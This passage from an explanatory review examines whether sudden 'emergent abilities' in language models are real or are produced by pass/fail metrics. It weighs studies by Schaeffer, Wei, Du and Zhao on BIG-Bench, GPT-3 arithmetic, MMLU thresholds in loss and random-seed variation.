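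Lu and colleagues concluded that the emergent abilities depended on few-shot learning. This dependence would give many benchmarks a common bottleneck, but it doesn't by itself show that few-shot learning appears at one model size. According to the survey, the result may not fully apply to newer models, which have changed a great deal since 2023.

The mix of easy and hard questions may also affect multiple-choice scores. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind* (2024), performance follows a U as models grow at some levels of difficulty and an inverted U at others. The two trends can cancel out, keeping the average flat while performance on both groups of questions changes. Scores on benchmarks with similar mixes of difficulty might then start rising at similar model sizes.

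Chance in training can also affect many benchmarks at once. Developers usually train one model at each size and run every benchmark on it, so an unusually good or bad training run affects all the curves at the same point. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* reports that Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that, near the scale of a jump, some training runs can succeed and others fail when only the random seed differs. It remains open whether a run that succeeds on one task also tends to succeed on others, as it would have to for this variation to make benchmarks jump together.

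Even a training run that goes well overall may not visibly raise every score. Suppose luck makes the 6.7-billion-parameter model in the earlier table perform like one twice its size. Its score on 20-token answers rises from 5% to 22%, but its score on 80-token answers stays below 1%. An unusual run mainly changes scores on tasks that are already on the steep part of their curves.

Finally, the model may change in a way that helps with many tasks. Wei points to BIG-Bench results where several partial-credit metrics rise sharply at the same threshold. If a pass/fail metric alone had created the flat stretch before the jump, the partial-credit scores should have started to improve in smaller models. But agreement between metrics on the same task doesn't show that different tasks share a cause.

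Real changes can also happen at different scales. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* also reports that Gu and colleagues (2025) trained models on web text mixed with synthetic biographies. The models' knowledge of the biographies rose sharply at a threshold in model size and at a threshold in the proportion of biographies in the data. Below that proportion, models memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times.

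If the model size needed to learn a kind of knowledge depends on how common that knowledge is in the training data, law and biology would probably have different thresholds. Real jumps in the two subjects would coincide only if both depended on the same internal change, or if their thresholds happened to be close.

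## What did the tests of the metric explanation find?

The formula for p^k shows how a pass/fail metric could turn steady improvement into a jump. To test whether this happened on real benchmarks, researchers have to score the same models in more than one way. The BIG-Bench team and Wei and colleagues compared metrics this way in 2022, and Schaeffer and colleagues ran a larger set of tests in 2023. The results are good evidence that the metric creates much of the jump in arithmetic. The evidence is weaker for multiple-choice tasks, where a better score on a continuous metric may not mean that a model knows more.

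### Early comparisons on BIG-Bench

According to Wei, the BIG-Bench paper found that the log-probability of the correct answers improved smoothly with scale. The paper also discussed whether the choice of metric might partly explain sudden rises in accuracy. Schaeffer and colleagues say their work turns that discussion into precise predictions.

Wei and colleagues checked the loss on the correct answers for six BIG-Bench tasks on which the scores of Google's LaMDA models had jumped. Three tasks required written answers: modified arithmetic, transliteration from the phonetic alphabet and unscrambling words. The other three were classification tasks. The loss fell on all six, even among models with up to about 27 billion parameters, whose scores were close to random. This suggests that the small models were improving even while their scores stayed flat.

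A falling loss doesn't necessarily mean that a model can do the task. Suppose a model learns only that the answer to a sum should be a three-digit number, and spreads its probability evenly over all 900 such numbers. Its loss on the right answer is 6.8, while a model that doesn't expect a number at all might have a loss of 20. The first model's loss is lower because it has learned something useful about the answer, but it still can't add.

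The loss curves weren't entirely smooth. On the three written tasks, Wei and colleagues saw an "elbow" in the loss at the scale where the scores began to rise sharply. Wei later wrote that the loss for modified arithmetic was slightly smoother than the score, but the loss for phonetic transliteration still had a large kink that broke the trend. The metric explanation assumes that loss falls smoothly, so it can't account for that kink.

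The jumps under partial-credit metrics mentioned earlier come from three written tasks that Wei and colleagues rescored with all the metrics BIG-Bench provided, including BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT. But Schaeffer and colleagues argue in an appendix that BLEU and a version of ROUGE themselves produce abrupt changes in score. BLEU measures how well an answer matches a reference text on runs of one, two, three and four words, and the whole score is zero if any of the four lengths has no matches. A three-word answer identical to the reference can therefore score zero, because it contains no run of four words. In simulations, the ROUGE score fell steeply when the share of wrong tokens rose from 5% to 10%.

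So the agreement between these metrics is weaker evidence for a real jump than it appears. But the appendix doesn't analyse BLEURT, and the kink in the transliteration loss doesn't depend on any of the three metrics.

### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered. After seeing two solved examples, the models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. The researchers collected answers in two ways, by always taking the model's most likely token and by sampling tokens at random according to their probabilities.

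The models' answers were scored by exact match and by token edit distance. Exact-match scores jumped on both tasks when the target had four or five digits, while edit-distance scores improved smoothly with model size. The answers were the same under both metrics, so only the metric could have changed the shape of the curve.

It doesn't show which curve describes the models' skill better. Four models are also too few to establish either a smooth curve or a sudden one. A break anywhere in the 26-fold gap between the two largest would have gone unnoticed.

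Some critics also object to the choice of edit distance. One commenter discussing the paper on the online forum LessWrong pointed out that benchmark designers chose accuracy before they had seen any scaling curves, whereas the smooth metrics came later and were used to explain the jumps away. The commenter asked what those metrics had successfully predicted. Another replied that partial credit for nearly correct answers is a natural idea, even if teachers rarely grade students by edit distance, and predicted that performance on most benchmarks would keep improving without jumps when measured by edit distance and the Brier score.

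The second experiment on GPT-3 avoids this objection because it keeps the exact-match metric. Schaeffer and colleagues generated more test questions to measure much lower success rates. All four models scored above chance on both tasks. The small models had appeared to score zero partly because the earlier tests had too few questions.

Beating chance is a low bar here, though. The sum of two random four-digit numbers lies between 2,000 and 19,998, so a blind guess is right about once in 18,000 attempts. A model that always answered 10,999, the most common sum, would be right once in 9,000. A model that was right once in 1,000 attempts would therefore be far above chance but still too inaccurate to be useful.

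The researchers also varied the length of the target from one to five digits. Since the sums have four or five digits, the shorter targets were presumably parts of answers. With each extra digit, exact match fell by roughly the same factor, while edit distance worsened by a similar amount. The formula predicts this if errors on different digits are roughly independent, so the result somewhat reduces doubt about that assumption for these two tasks.

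### Which BIG-Bench metrics show jumps?

Arithmetic results from one model series are weak evidence about the dozens of other claimed jumps. The outputs of most other models weren't public, so Schaeffer and colleagues used published scores. They examined combinations of task, metric and model family to see whether the jumps were associated with particular metrics. They argued that if the abilities were real, a jump should appear under every reasonable metric for the task.

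To find possible jumps, they used a formula that BIG-Bench's creators had called breakthroughness. In Schaeffer and colleagues' paper it is the emergence score:

Emergence score = ± (highest score − lowest score) / √(median of the squared steps)

A step is the change in score from one model to the next larger one. The sign is positive if the highest score belongs to a larger model than the lowest. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) gives the formula alongside another BIG-Bench measure, linearity, which uses the mean of the squared steps instead of the median. One large step raises the mean a lot but hardly affects the median, so a jump produces high breakthroughness and low linearity. The table shows this for two invented series of five models.

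| Scores, smallest to largest model | Breakthroughness | Linearity |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 6, 60 | 37 | 2.1 |
| 2, 16.5, 31, 45.5, 60 | 4 | 4 |

The emergence score can be high even when nothing has emerged, for example when one model in the middle of a long flat series scores well by chance. If more than half of the steps are exactly zero, as can happen on a short exact-match test, the formula divides by zero. Schaeffer and colleagues say that the score only suggests emergence, so they also used Wei's hand-made list of emergent abilities.

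At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed a possible jump by the emergence score. Four of the 39 did by the hand-made list, and two metrics, multiple-choice accuracy and exact match, accounted for more than 92% of the claimed abilities. Stanford HAI's news article about the preprint gives different totals, with no emergence on 25 of 29 metrics, but this also leaves four with jumps.

Schaeffer and colleagues don't report how common the two metrics are, and without that the 92% figure means little. If 92% of all task-metric pairs in BIG-Bench used one of them, jumps would be no more common under them than under the rest, as expected if the metric made no difference. If half of the pairs did, jumps would be about 11.5 times as common under them as under the rest.

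If each task has one preferred metric, the other 37 metrics must belong to at least 37 of the 210 tasks that Wei and colleagues sorted, which leaves at most 82% of tasks for the two pass/fail metrics. Jumps are then roughly 2.5 times as common under those two metrics as under the others, at least. So jumps are probably more concentrated in the two metrics than their share of tasks alone would produce, but the difference may be much smaller than it appears from the 92% figure.

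The tasks also differ in more than their metrics. Several of the 39 metrics measure gender bias, which may not involve any skill that a larger model could acquire. The absence of jumps under those metrics is therefore weak evidence that pass/fail scoring causes jumps elsewhere. Also, if Wei judged each task only by its preferred metric, his list could not show a task jumping on one metric and improving smoothly on another.

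Some BIG-Bench tasks also improved smoothly despite pass/fail scoring. Wei and colleagues list several simple arithmetic tasks among the smooth ones, including one that is multiple choice, judging by its name.

Schaeffer and colleagues warn that testing many combinations of task, metric and model family can produce false jumps by chance. They estimate roughly a million combinations for BIG-Bench, based on 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and 10 model families, but those figures multiply to only 88,000. Even that assumes that every metric applies to every task, which can't be true of a gender-bias score. With one preferred metric per task, there would be about 2,200 combinations. If noise produced a false jump in one combination in a thousand, there would be about 88 false jumps among the 88,000 combinations but only about two among the 2,200.

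The warning is still sensible for jumps that appear once, on a small test, in a single model family. It matters less for a benchmark such as MMLU, on which GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla all rose far above chance. The meta-analysis counts the metrics that show jumps but doesn't test whether tasks that share a metric jump at the same model size.

### The dispute over the Brier score

Comparing two metrics on the same task avoids the problem that some metrics are used more often than others. Schaeffer and colleagues could do this for LaMDA because BIG-Bench had published the model's outputs. They picked tasks on which LaMDA jumped under multiple-choice accuracy, and when they rescored them with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared. They took this as evidence that the metric had caused the jumps.

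Du et al. objected that a model's Brier score can fall because the model changes how it guesses, so they count a four-option score as progress only below 0.75. In their example, a model puts all its probability on A for every question. If A, B, C and D are correct equally often, it scores 1.5 on average, twice the score of a model that always gives each option 25%, yet neither model has learned anything about how the questions relate to the answers.

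Du et al. then applied this argument to the four tasks that Schaeffer and colleagues had plotted, which had two, two, four and five options. One of the smallest model's scores, 0.25 on a task about Swahili proverbs, seemed too low to be an ordinary Brier score, so Du et al. inferred that Schaeffer and colleagues had divided each score by the number of options. If so, a model that assigns equal probability to every option would score as follows.

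| Options | Brier score for even guessing | Divided by the number of options |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

Du et al. found that only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing when measured against these baselines. If so, the smooth curves that seemed to remove the jumps would mostly show small models becoming less wrong than a guesser that puts full confidence in one answer, but still no better than one that gives every answer equal probability.

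The assumption matters only for the tasks with four and five options. For two options, Schaeffer and colleagues define the score as the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the right answer, which gives 0.25 for a 50/50 guess without further division. On the other two tasks, the objection depends on whether Du et al. guessed the scoring correctly, though their reason for doubting the alternative is plausible.

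However, an overconfident model can have some ability at a task and still get a Brier score worse than the baseline. Suppose a model picks the right one of two options 60% of the time but always with 99% confidence. By the two-option definition it scores about 0.39, which is worse than an even guess. But the small LaMDA models' accuracy was also close to chance, and the two results together make it likely that they had very little ability.

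The LaMDA test shows that probabilities were changing before accuracy did, but not that knowledge was growing steadily. Whether a smooth Brier curve can help forecast a jump is a separate question.

### Comparing right and wrong options

Comparing the probability of the right option with the probabilities of the wrong ones is a better way to look for hidden progress on multiple-choice tasks. Wei and colleagues did this for their three classification tasks. As the models grew, the loss fell on both right and wrong options, which seems impossible if the probabilities must add up to 1.

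They explain that larger models gave less extreme probabilities. Suppose a small model takes a two-option test and gives 99% to one option at random and 1% to the other. Its average loss on the right option is 2.31, because the loss is very large whenever it favors the wrong one. A larger model that gives 50% to each has a loss of 0.69. The average loss on the wrong option falls by exactly the same amount, even though the larger model is no better at telling which option is right.

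On each task, the average log-probabilities of the right and wrong options eventually separated, and performance rose substantially at the scale where they did. One of the three tasks had only 32 questions, so its curve may be noisy. But the result fits Du et al.'s objection well, since the early improvement in loss on these tasks need not have involved any ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

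*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) found something similar in a different model series. It compared 12 BIG-Bench tasks that improved gradually with 6 "breakthrough" tasks that improved suddenly, and tracked the perplexity of right and wrong options. Perplexity is the exponential of the average per-token loss, so lower is better. On the breakthrough tasks, accuracy rose sharply once the models' perplexity on validation text fell below 8 (a loss of about 2.1). In the 30-billion- and 175-billion-parameter models, the perplexity gap between right and wrong options began to widen at the same point.

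Du et al. disagree with others who have used the BIG-Bench data to support the metric explanation. The perplexity of the correct option fell smoothly on almost all the tasks, but the perplexity of the wrong options fell too, and Du et al. argue that only the difference between them measures a model's ability to choose the correct option.

On the breakthrough tasks, the gap between right and wrong options apparently didn't widen gradually while accuracy stayed flat, though as a continuous measure it could have. Multiple-choice accuracy on these tasks therefore doesn't seem to have hidden a long period of growing skill, unlike exact-match scores in arithmetic. The evidence covers only six tasks, which were selected because they broke through. They are plotted as a group, so the evidence can't show whether each task began improving at the same perplexity or whether a few of them dominate the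 curve.

### Making jumps in vision networks

Schaeffer and colleagues also tried to create jumps in image-processing networks, which they chose because they knew of no abrupt transitions in such models' abilities. If they could produce a jump by changing how they scored the networks, it would show that a metric can create one without any special change in the network.

The researchers first trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then try to rebuild it. As the compressed layer grew, the average squared error in the rebuilt images fell smoothly. They then defined a metric that counted an image as correct if its error was below a cutoff. For particular cutoffs, the share of correct images rose suddenly at a certain network size.

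Two experiments on other kinds of network varied how many images a model had to classify correctly to earn a point. One used transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on handwritten characters from many alphabets. The other used convolutional networks, an older design for images, on handwritten digits. A model scored 1 if it classified every image in a group correctly and 0 otherwise. The arithmetic is the same as for a written answer of several tokens. If single-image accuracy rises from 70% to 90% to 99%, the chance of getting ten independent images right rises from 3% to 35% to 90%.

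These experiments prove that a metric can create a jump that looks like the published ones, but they can't show that the published jumps arose in the same way. The researchers designed the new scores to produce a sharp rise, whereas exact match was already a standard metric for language tasks. They also judged the resemblance by eye, and such judgments can differ. They compared the autoencoder curve with a published "emergent ability" on BIG-Bench's periodic elements task, but Wei and colleagues had classified that task as one on which models improved smoothly.

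In the vision experiments, accuracy rose smoothly with network size when the convolutional networks classified one digit at a time, even though each digit earned either full credit or none, essentially as in multiple-choice scoring. The jump came from requiring many correct answers in a row. The experiment is therefore a good model of exact match on long answers, but it gives little support to the idea that multiple-choice accuracy creates jumps. The autoencoder cutoff comes closer to supporting that idea, but it produces a sharp rise only if many images pass the cutoff at similar network sizes.

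### How far the claim goes

Schaeffer and colleagues attributed less to the metric in the published paper than in the preprint. They first called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities", but in the published version they called it "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities". They also added a limitations section stating that nothing in the paper should be read as claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities, though the preprint's discussion already included a similar disclaimer.

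Schaeffer and colleagues accept that some abilities might appear abruptly because the scaling law itself has a break, while other jumps come from the metric. That is easier to defend than the claim that the metric explains every jump. Stanford HAI's article gives a different impression, because it quotes Schaeffer as saying that the mirage of emergent abilities exists only because of the choice of metric and disappears when researchers change it.

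Schaeffer and colleagues also note as a limitation that they couldn't collect new answers from PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla, because those models were private. They rescored GPT-3's answers on two arithmetic tasks and LaMDA's on a handful of BIG-Bench tasks. They didn't rescore MMLU, so the largest cluster of claimed jumps in a single benchmark, the 44 subjects listed under Chinchilla, went untested.

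## Do any jumps survive continuous metrics?

Schaeffer and colleagues never rescored MMLU, but Du et al. did, using models they had trained themselves. The scores stayed at chance and then rose under two continuous metrics as well as under accuracy. This is direct evidence that something other than pass/fail scoring can cause a long flat stretch on a major benchmark, but weaker evidence that the models changed suddenly or that results on several benchmarks confirm the change.

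### Three models followed through training

Du et al. plotted scores against pre-training loss instead of model size. Size alone doesn't show how much a model has learned, because a small model trained on more text can reach the same loss as a large one trained on less. They trained models with 1.5 billion and 6 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens each, and a 32-billion-parameter model on 2.5 trillion. They tested a saved copy, or checkpoint, about every 43 billion tokens. With roughly 60 to 70 checkpoints per model, the points on their curves are much closer together than those in the GPT-3 and Chinchilla series. All three models had the same design, the same tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) and the same 4:1 mix of English and Chinese text.

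The twelve benchmarks covered six kinds of task, each in English and in Chinese. On eight of them, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark called C-Eval, the maths word problems of GSM8K and a Chinese version of GSM8K. On these, models of all three sizes did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. Checkpoints from models of different sizes fell on the same curve when their scores were plotted against loss, but on most benchmarks they didn't when plotted against training computation.

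A checkpoint from the middle of a run differs slightly from a finished model, because developers shrink the training updates towards the end. Du et al. therefore also trained 28 smaller models to completion, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 to 500 billion tokens. Their results fell on shared curves too. However, all 28 models stayed close to chance on the four late benchmarks, so they support the flat part of the curve but don't test the rise.

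For MMLU and C-Eval, the researchers also recorded the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The probability began to rise at about the same loss as accuracy. The Brier score began to improve earlier, but it became better than 0.75, the score for giving all four options equal probability, only beyond the threshold.

The probability a model gives the correct option is the cleaner test. In these two benchmarks, each letter is correct equally often. If a model's probabilities for the four letters add up to 1, a model that ignores the question will give the correct option 25% on average, whether it always puts all its probability on A or spreads it evenly. Becoming less overconfident can't raise this average, so a rise must come from some link between the questions and the answers.

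Noise from guessing can't have hidden much improvement on MMLU either. With 14,042 questions, the standard error at chance accuracy is about 0.4 percentage points, so a one-point gain would probably have been visible. C-Eval had 1,346 questions and a standard error of 1.2 points, so a small early gain could have gone unnoticed.

However, neither benchmark jumped at the threshold. Du et al. write that performance "gradually climbs" once the loss is below 2.2. Their formula for an emergent ability sets performance to zero when the loss is above the threshold and lets it rise in any way as the loss falls further, so it allows a gradual rise as well as a sudden one. Both the flat stretch and the point where it ends remained after the metric changed. How steep the rise looks depends on how quickly the loss falls with the quantity on the chart's horizontal axis.

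### Same metric, different curves

The table groups the twelve benchmarks by metric and by the shape of their curves.

| Metric | Improved from the start | Level of guessing until a loss of about 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice accuracy | HellaSwag, RACE, WinoGrande, ClozeT, CLUEWSC, C3 | MMLU, C-Eval |
| Exact match | TriviaQA, NLPCC-KBQA | GSM8K, GSM8K-Chinese |

RACE and MMLU are the closest comparison. Both consist of multiple-choice exam questions, and both were tested on the same checkpoints with a few solved examples in the prompt and scored by accuracy. RACE scores rose from the start but MMLU scores didn't, so a pass/fail metric isn't enough to produce a jump.

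The metric explanation can more easily account for the divergence between the exact-match benchmarks, TriviaQA and GSM8K. TriviaQA answers are short facts, whereas a GSM8K answer is correct only if several steps of working are correct. The p^k formula therefore predicts a much longer flat stretch on GSM8K. Answer length can't explain why RACE and MMLU diverged, because both are scored by multiple-choice accuracy.

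Du et al. suggest that the cause is difficulty. RACE supplies an article to read, while MMLU requires knowledge from high-school, college and professional exams. This would explain why MMLU improves later or more slowly, but it explains the flat stretch less well. A benchmark with 57 subjects presumably contains some easy questions, which should have raised the average early on. Scores on harder questions may have fallen at the same time and kept the average flat, as *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind* found in other models.

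### Do the four thresholds confirm each other?

If benchmarks share a threshold in loss, they will also leave chance at the same model size. Du et al. show this by combining their threshold with a scaling law:

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

Here L∞ is the floor below which the loss can't fall, and N₀ and α are fitted constants. Setting L(N) equal to the threshold η and solving for N gives the size at which a model gets past it:

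N = N₀ / (η − L∞)^(1/α)

This expression doesn't depend on the metric, so it provides a separate reason for several benchmarks to jump together. It also shows how closely their loss thresholds must agree for the jumps to coincide. In Kaplan's formula, which has no floor, a loss of 2.2 corresponds to about 2.7 billion parameters and a loss of 2.1 to about 5.1 billion. Those sizes don't apply to Du et al.'s models, but they illustrate how sensitive model size is to the threshold. Two thresholds that both look like "about 2.2" on a chart could differ by nearly a factor of two in model size.

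Scores on four benchmarks, covering exams and mathematics in two languages, start to rise at the same loss. These results are not fully independent, because they all come from the same three training runs on the same corpus, and a peculiarity of the data would affect them all. The benchmarks also overlap. GSM8K-Chinese is a machine translation of GSM8K, proofread by people, so a model that reads Chinese and can solve one can probably solve the other. MMLU and C-Eval both test exam knowledge with four-option questions.

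The researchers used continuous metrics only for MMLU and C-Eval. They still scored GSM8K and its translation by exact match, which could itself have produced the flat stretch in those results. So only one kind of benchmark, in two languages, shows a threshold that doesn't come from pass/fail scoring. The agreement between the three model sizes is better evidence than the agreement between the four benchmarks, because the three models at least came from separate training runs.

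*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports that several continuous measures of a small model's language, including word length and vocabulary, broke at the same point in training, and treats this as "converging evidence" of a genuine reorganisation. But most of these measures would change at once if the model started to spell whole words correctly. Their agreement makes it more likely that something changed in the model, but they aren't independent pieces of evidence.

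Different abilities can also have different thresholds in the same models. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) repeated Du et al.'s analysis with small models on an artificial recall task. Models of different sizes mostly changed at the same loss, as Du et al. would predict, though in one comparison the smallest changed at a loss about 0.02 higher than the rest. But the threshold was about 0.065 for one part of the task and slightly above 0.1 for another. The shared threshold of 2.2 therefore applies to four benchmarks in one set of runs, and other abilities may not share it.

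### Does the threshold hold in other models?

Du et al. looked at two other model series, LLaMA and Pythia. In both, loss predicted scores regardless of model size, except early in the training of the largest LLaMA model. They couldn't test the threshold with either series, because even the largest Pythia model didn't beat chance on MMLU or GSM8K, and LLaMA's developers hadn't published checkpoints or the relevant curves. In their own models, Du et al. found similar turning points on three BIG-Bench tasks.

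*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) is a partial replication that followed checkpoints of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters and observed emergence on both MMLU and GSM8K with few-shot prompts. Training the models further on a task made the ability appear in less capable ones, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of research on what happens inside neural networks. So a model can be taught a task before it reaches the point where its few-shot score rises sharply.

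The loss value of 2.2 doesn't transfer to other models, because per-token loss depends on the tokeniser as well as the corpus. Suppose one model's tokeniser splits a word into two tokens, each with a loss of 1.1, and another's keeps the word whole. If both models give the word the same probability, the second has a loss of 2.2 on its single token. Performance on the breakthrough tasks in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* began to rise sharply at a loss of about 2.1, but the similar value doesn't confirm a common threshold.

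The text used to measure the loss also matters. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) shows that changing this text can reverse which of two training corpora looks better. It describes loss and task scores as surprisingly well correlated, but the relationship as "far from absolute".

An experiment by Elhady and colleagues (2025), described in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, shows more clearly that models with similar loss can differ in ability. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model further on Basque, Arabic or Indonesian. One version was trained only on the new language, while the other's training data also included 20% English. The two reached almost the same perplexity in the new language, yet their accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks differed by up to seven points. In Basque, the accuracy of the version with English rose eight points between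 training steps 2,000 and 4,000, while that of the other never rose sharply. Within the first 2,000 steps, the version without English had lost nearly all its ability to learn from examples in a prompt.

Du et al. limit their claim that equal loss means equal performance to a fixed corpus. Elhady's two versions were trained on different text, so the experiment does not directly contradict that claim, although the survey says it does. But it does count against the idea that reaching a certain loss causes an ability to emerge. The survey suggests that falling loss and emerging abilities may have a common cause.

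Learning from examples in the prompt might be part of that cause. Du et al. gave their models solved examples on eight of the twelve benchmarks, including all four that showed a threshold. However, the other four, RACE, TriviaQA and two Chinese benchmarks, improved from the start. Learning from examples could still be necessary for the late benchmarks, but something else must have held them back.

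Elhady's experiment also gives some support to the metric explanation. In the version without English, the gap between the model's probabilities for right and wrong options began to deteriorate immediately. Accuracy, a pass/fail metric, changed only around step 3,000, once the gradual deterioration was large enough to alter which option ranked highest.

### Learning to answer with a letter

On MMLU, the obstacle may have been the question format. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, distinguishes two formats. In the letter format, the prompt lists the options and the model has to predict the label of the right one. In the cloze format, the software inserts each option into the answer slot and compares the probabilities the model assigns to their text. *OLMES* notes that the letter format is unnatural for a model that has only learned to continue text. *Quantifying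 Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) shows an MMLU template for each format. Solved examples end with a letter in one template and with the text of the answer in the other, which doesn't list the options.

A benchmark's format can make scores improve much later in training. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) cites results showing that SmolLM2, a small open model, beat 25% on letter-format MMLU only after 6 trillion tokens of training, while its score on the cloze version levelled off much earlier. The paper concludes that small models struggle mainly with the format. It also reports that, among models pre-trained on more than 10 trillion tokens, base and instruction-tuned versions scored about the same on letter-format MMLU, which suggests that the base models had already learned the format.

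If Du et al.'s continuous metrics used the probabilities of the four answer letters, the threshold on MMLU could reflect a real jump in models' ability to answer by letter, while their knowledge of the subjects grew smoothly.

Cloze scores can also mislead, though, because a model may give an option a high probability for its common wording, whether or not it answers the question. *OLMES* points out that there is no single way to adjust the probabilities, and that the format can't properly handle an option such as "none of the above". An early gain on the cloze version therefore only suggests early knowledge.

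*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) compared formats in a single training run. The model became competent at completing statements and filling in blanks after 70,000 steps, at open questions after 85,000 and at multiple choice after 99,000. One would expect this order if models learn facts before they learn to choose between labelled options. But competence at a negated form of multiple choice emerged only at 868,000 steps, nearly nine times as late as the ordinary form, so familiarity with multiple choice was not enough for that task.

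RACE also complicates the format explanation. If Du et al.'s models answered RACE by letter, they could already use the letters well before the loss reached 2.2, while MMLU was still at chance. Scoring both benchmarks in both formats at the same checkpoints would test the format explanation. The letter format can't explain GSM8K, since its answers are numbers.

Other evidence also suggests that models carry information relevant to MMLU long before their accuracy changes. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes DataDecide, a collection of models trained on 25 corpora at 14 scales to help developers choose training data. With continuous metrics based on likelihood, tiny models using 0.01% of the target computation made MMLU and four other benchmarks more than 80% predictable. This is evidence against the view that nothing relevant happens before a threshold,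 but it doesn't show that the tiny models had learned any answers. A corpus with more textbook prose, for example, might raise the likelihood that a small model assigns to exam answers and also help a large model learn the facts.

### The same model trained many times

The curves discussed so far mostly come from one training run at each model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (revised February 2026), Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers of each size with many random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. They used 250 seeds per size for counting and 200 for addition. They trained the addition models on lengths of up to 35 digits and tested them at 40 digits.

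At many model sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that failed and one that largely succeeded, with few in between. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common score jumped when the successful group became the larger one.

Suppose that successful runs score 90% and failed runs score 0%, and that the chance of success is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five increasing model sizes. The average over many runs then rises evenly from 9% to 81%. A researcher who trains one model at each size has a 57% chance of seeing a single jump from 0% to 90%, which could fall between any two neighbouring sizes, and a 41% chance of seeing the score drop at least once as models grow. In their experiments, Zhao and colleagues found some seeds with abrupt curves and others with nearly straight ones.

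Exact match on such long sums is a strict metric, so they also tried a continuous one. For each answer, they took the highest loss on any single token, because an average over all the tokens would hide one badly wrong digit. The runs still formed two groups.

Training large language models from scratch this many times would cost too much, so for MMLU, Zhao and colleagues reset the last attention layer and the output layer of two Qwen2.5 models (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) to new random weights. They then trained the models further on news text mixed with MMLU training questions. They report 80 such restarts for each mixture, though an appendix gives only 20 for the larger model.

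With 5% MMLU questions in the mixture, most of the smaller models scored near 0%. With 10%, some stayed near 0% and others scored 25% or more. Above 20%, they all scored around chance or better. The larger model already did so with 10%.

The loss on the MMLU answers also formed clusters. For the smaller model with 10% MMLU questions, a dip test, which measures how far results depart from the closest single-peaked distribution, gave a p-value below 0.001. Results drawn from a single-peaked distribution would depart that far less than once in a thousand times. But the models' general training loss had one smooth peak. In some mixtures, weak models that formed one group by accuracy split into separate groups by loss on MMLU.

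These results show that a sharp jump from one model to the next can be real even though the probability of success changes gradually with scale. The gap between failed and successful runs remained under a continuous metric, which should have produced a smooth curve if the metric explained the jump. Near the scale where the ability appeared, some runs acquired it and others of the same size didn't, which doesn't fit the opposing view that an ability becomes available at a particular scale.

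Zhao and colleagues found a minimum size for success. No counting model with a single layer could handle sequences longer than those in its training data, however wide the layer. In the addition models, a group of successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers, or at two attention heads (the units that draw information from earlier tokens) per layer. These sizes were well below those at which most runs succeeded, so a curve drawn from one run per size would usually put the threshold too high.

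The MMLU experiment is a poor substitute for repeated pre-training. Every restart of a model began with the same trained weights in most of the network, so it mainly had to relearn how to use them, whereas complete runs could also produce models with different knowledge. MMLU questions made up a far larger share of the data than they would in ordinary web text. The experiment also had only two model sizes, so the share of MMLU questions had to stand in for scale.

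The failed Qwen models also scored near 0% because they didn't follow the multiple-choice format. Software that compares only the four letters would probably have given them about 25%. The main split was therefore between models that could answer in the required form and models that couldn't. The published MMLU curves for GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla start at 25%, so their rise may have a different cause.

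If chance played a large part in ordinary pre-training, repeated runs should acquire abilities at noticeably different times. But Barez and colleagues report that van der Wal and colleagues (2025) found that abilities generally emerged at similar stages in runs with different seeds, although a few runs differed substantially. Du et al.'s three models also began to improve at about the same loss. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain most jumps, but it could still mislead a researcher who has only one run at each size. Barez and colleagues' review isn't wholly independent of the dispute, since Naomi Saphra co-wrote both it and Zhao's paper.

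How similar the timing looks also depends on the definition of emergence. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compared the order in which tasks emerged in 36 pairs of models, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when two orders are identical. The average correlation was 0.86 when a task counted as learned once its score passed 0.5, but 0.53 when it counted as learned once a model reached half its own best score.

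### Breaks outside the benchmarks

Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all. They point to sharp changes in continuous metrics, in the loss on single examples, and inside models during training. They leave open which changes in behaviour reflect a change in a model's internal mechanism. A sharp change in a continuous metric doesn't settle that question, because in controlled experiments they describe, many attention heads changed gradually but their combined effect was abrupt.

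Gu and colleagues' experiments with synthetic biographies suggest a possible mechanism for real thresholds. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, the jumps in what their models memorised also appeared in the loss on held-out text. In their theory, training allocates a model's limited capacity to whatever lowers the loss most. If the loss on web text falls with model size M as A × M^(−α) + C, the benefit of giving web text a little more capacity shrinks in proportion to 1/M^(α+1). The benefit of memorising a biography depends on how often its facts appear. The model starts to learn the biographies when the benefit for web text drops below the benefit of memorising them.

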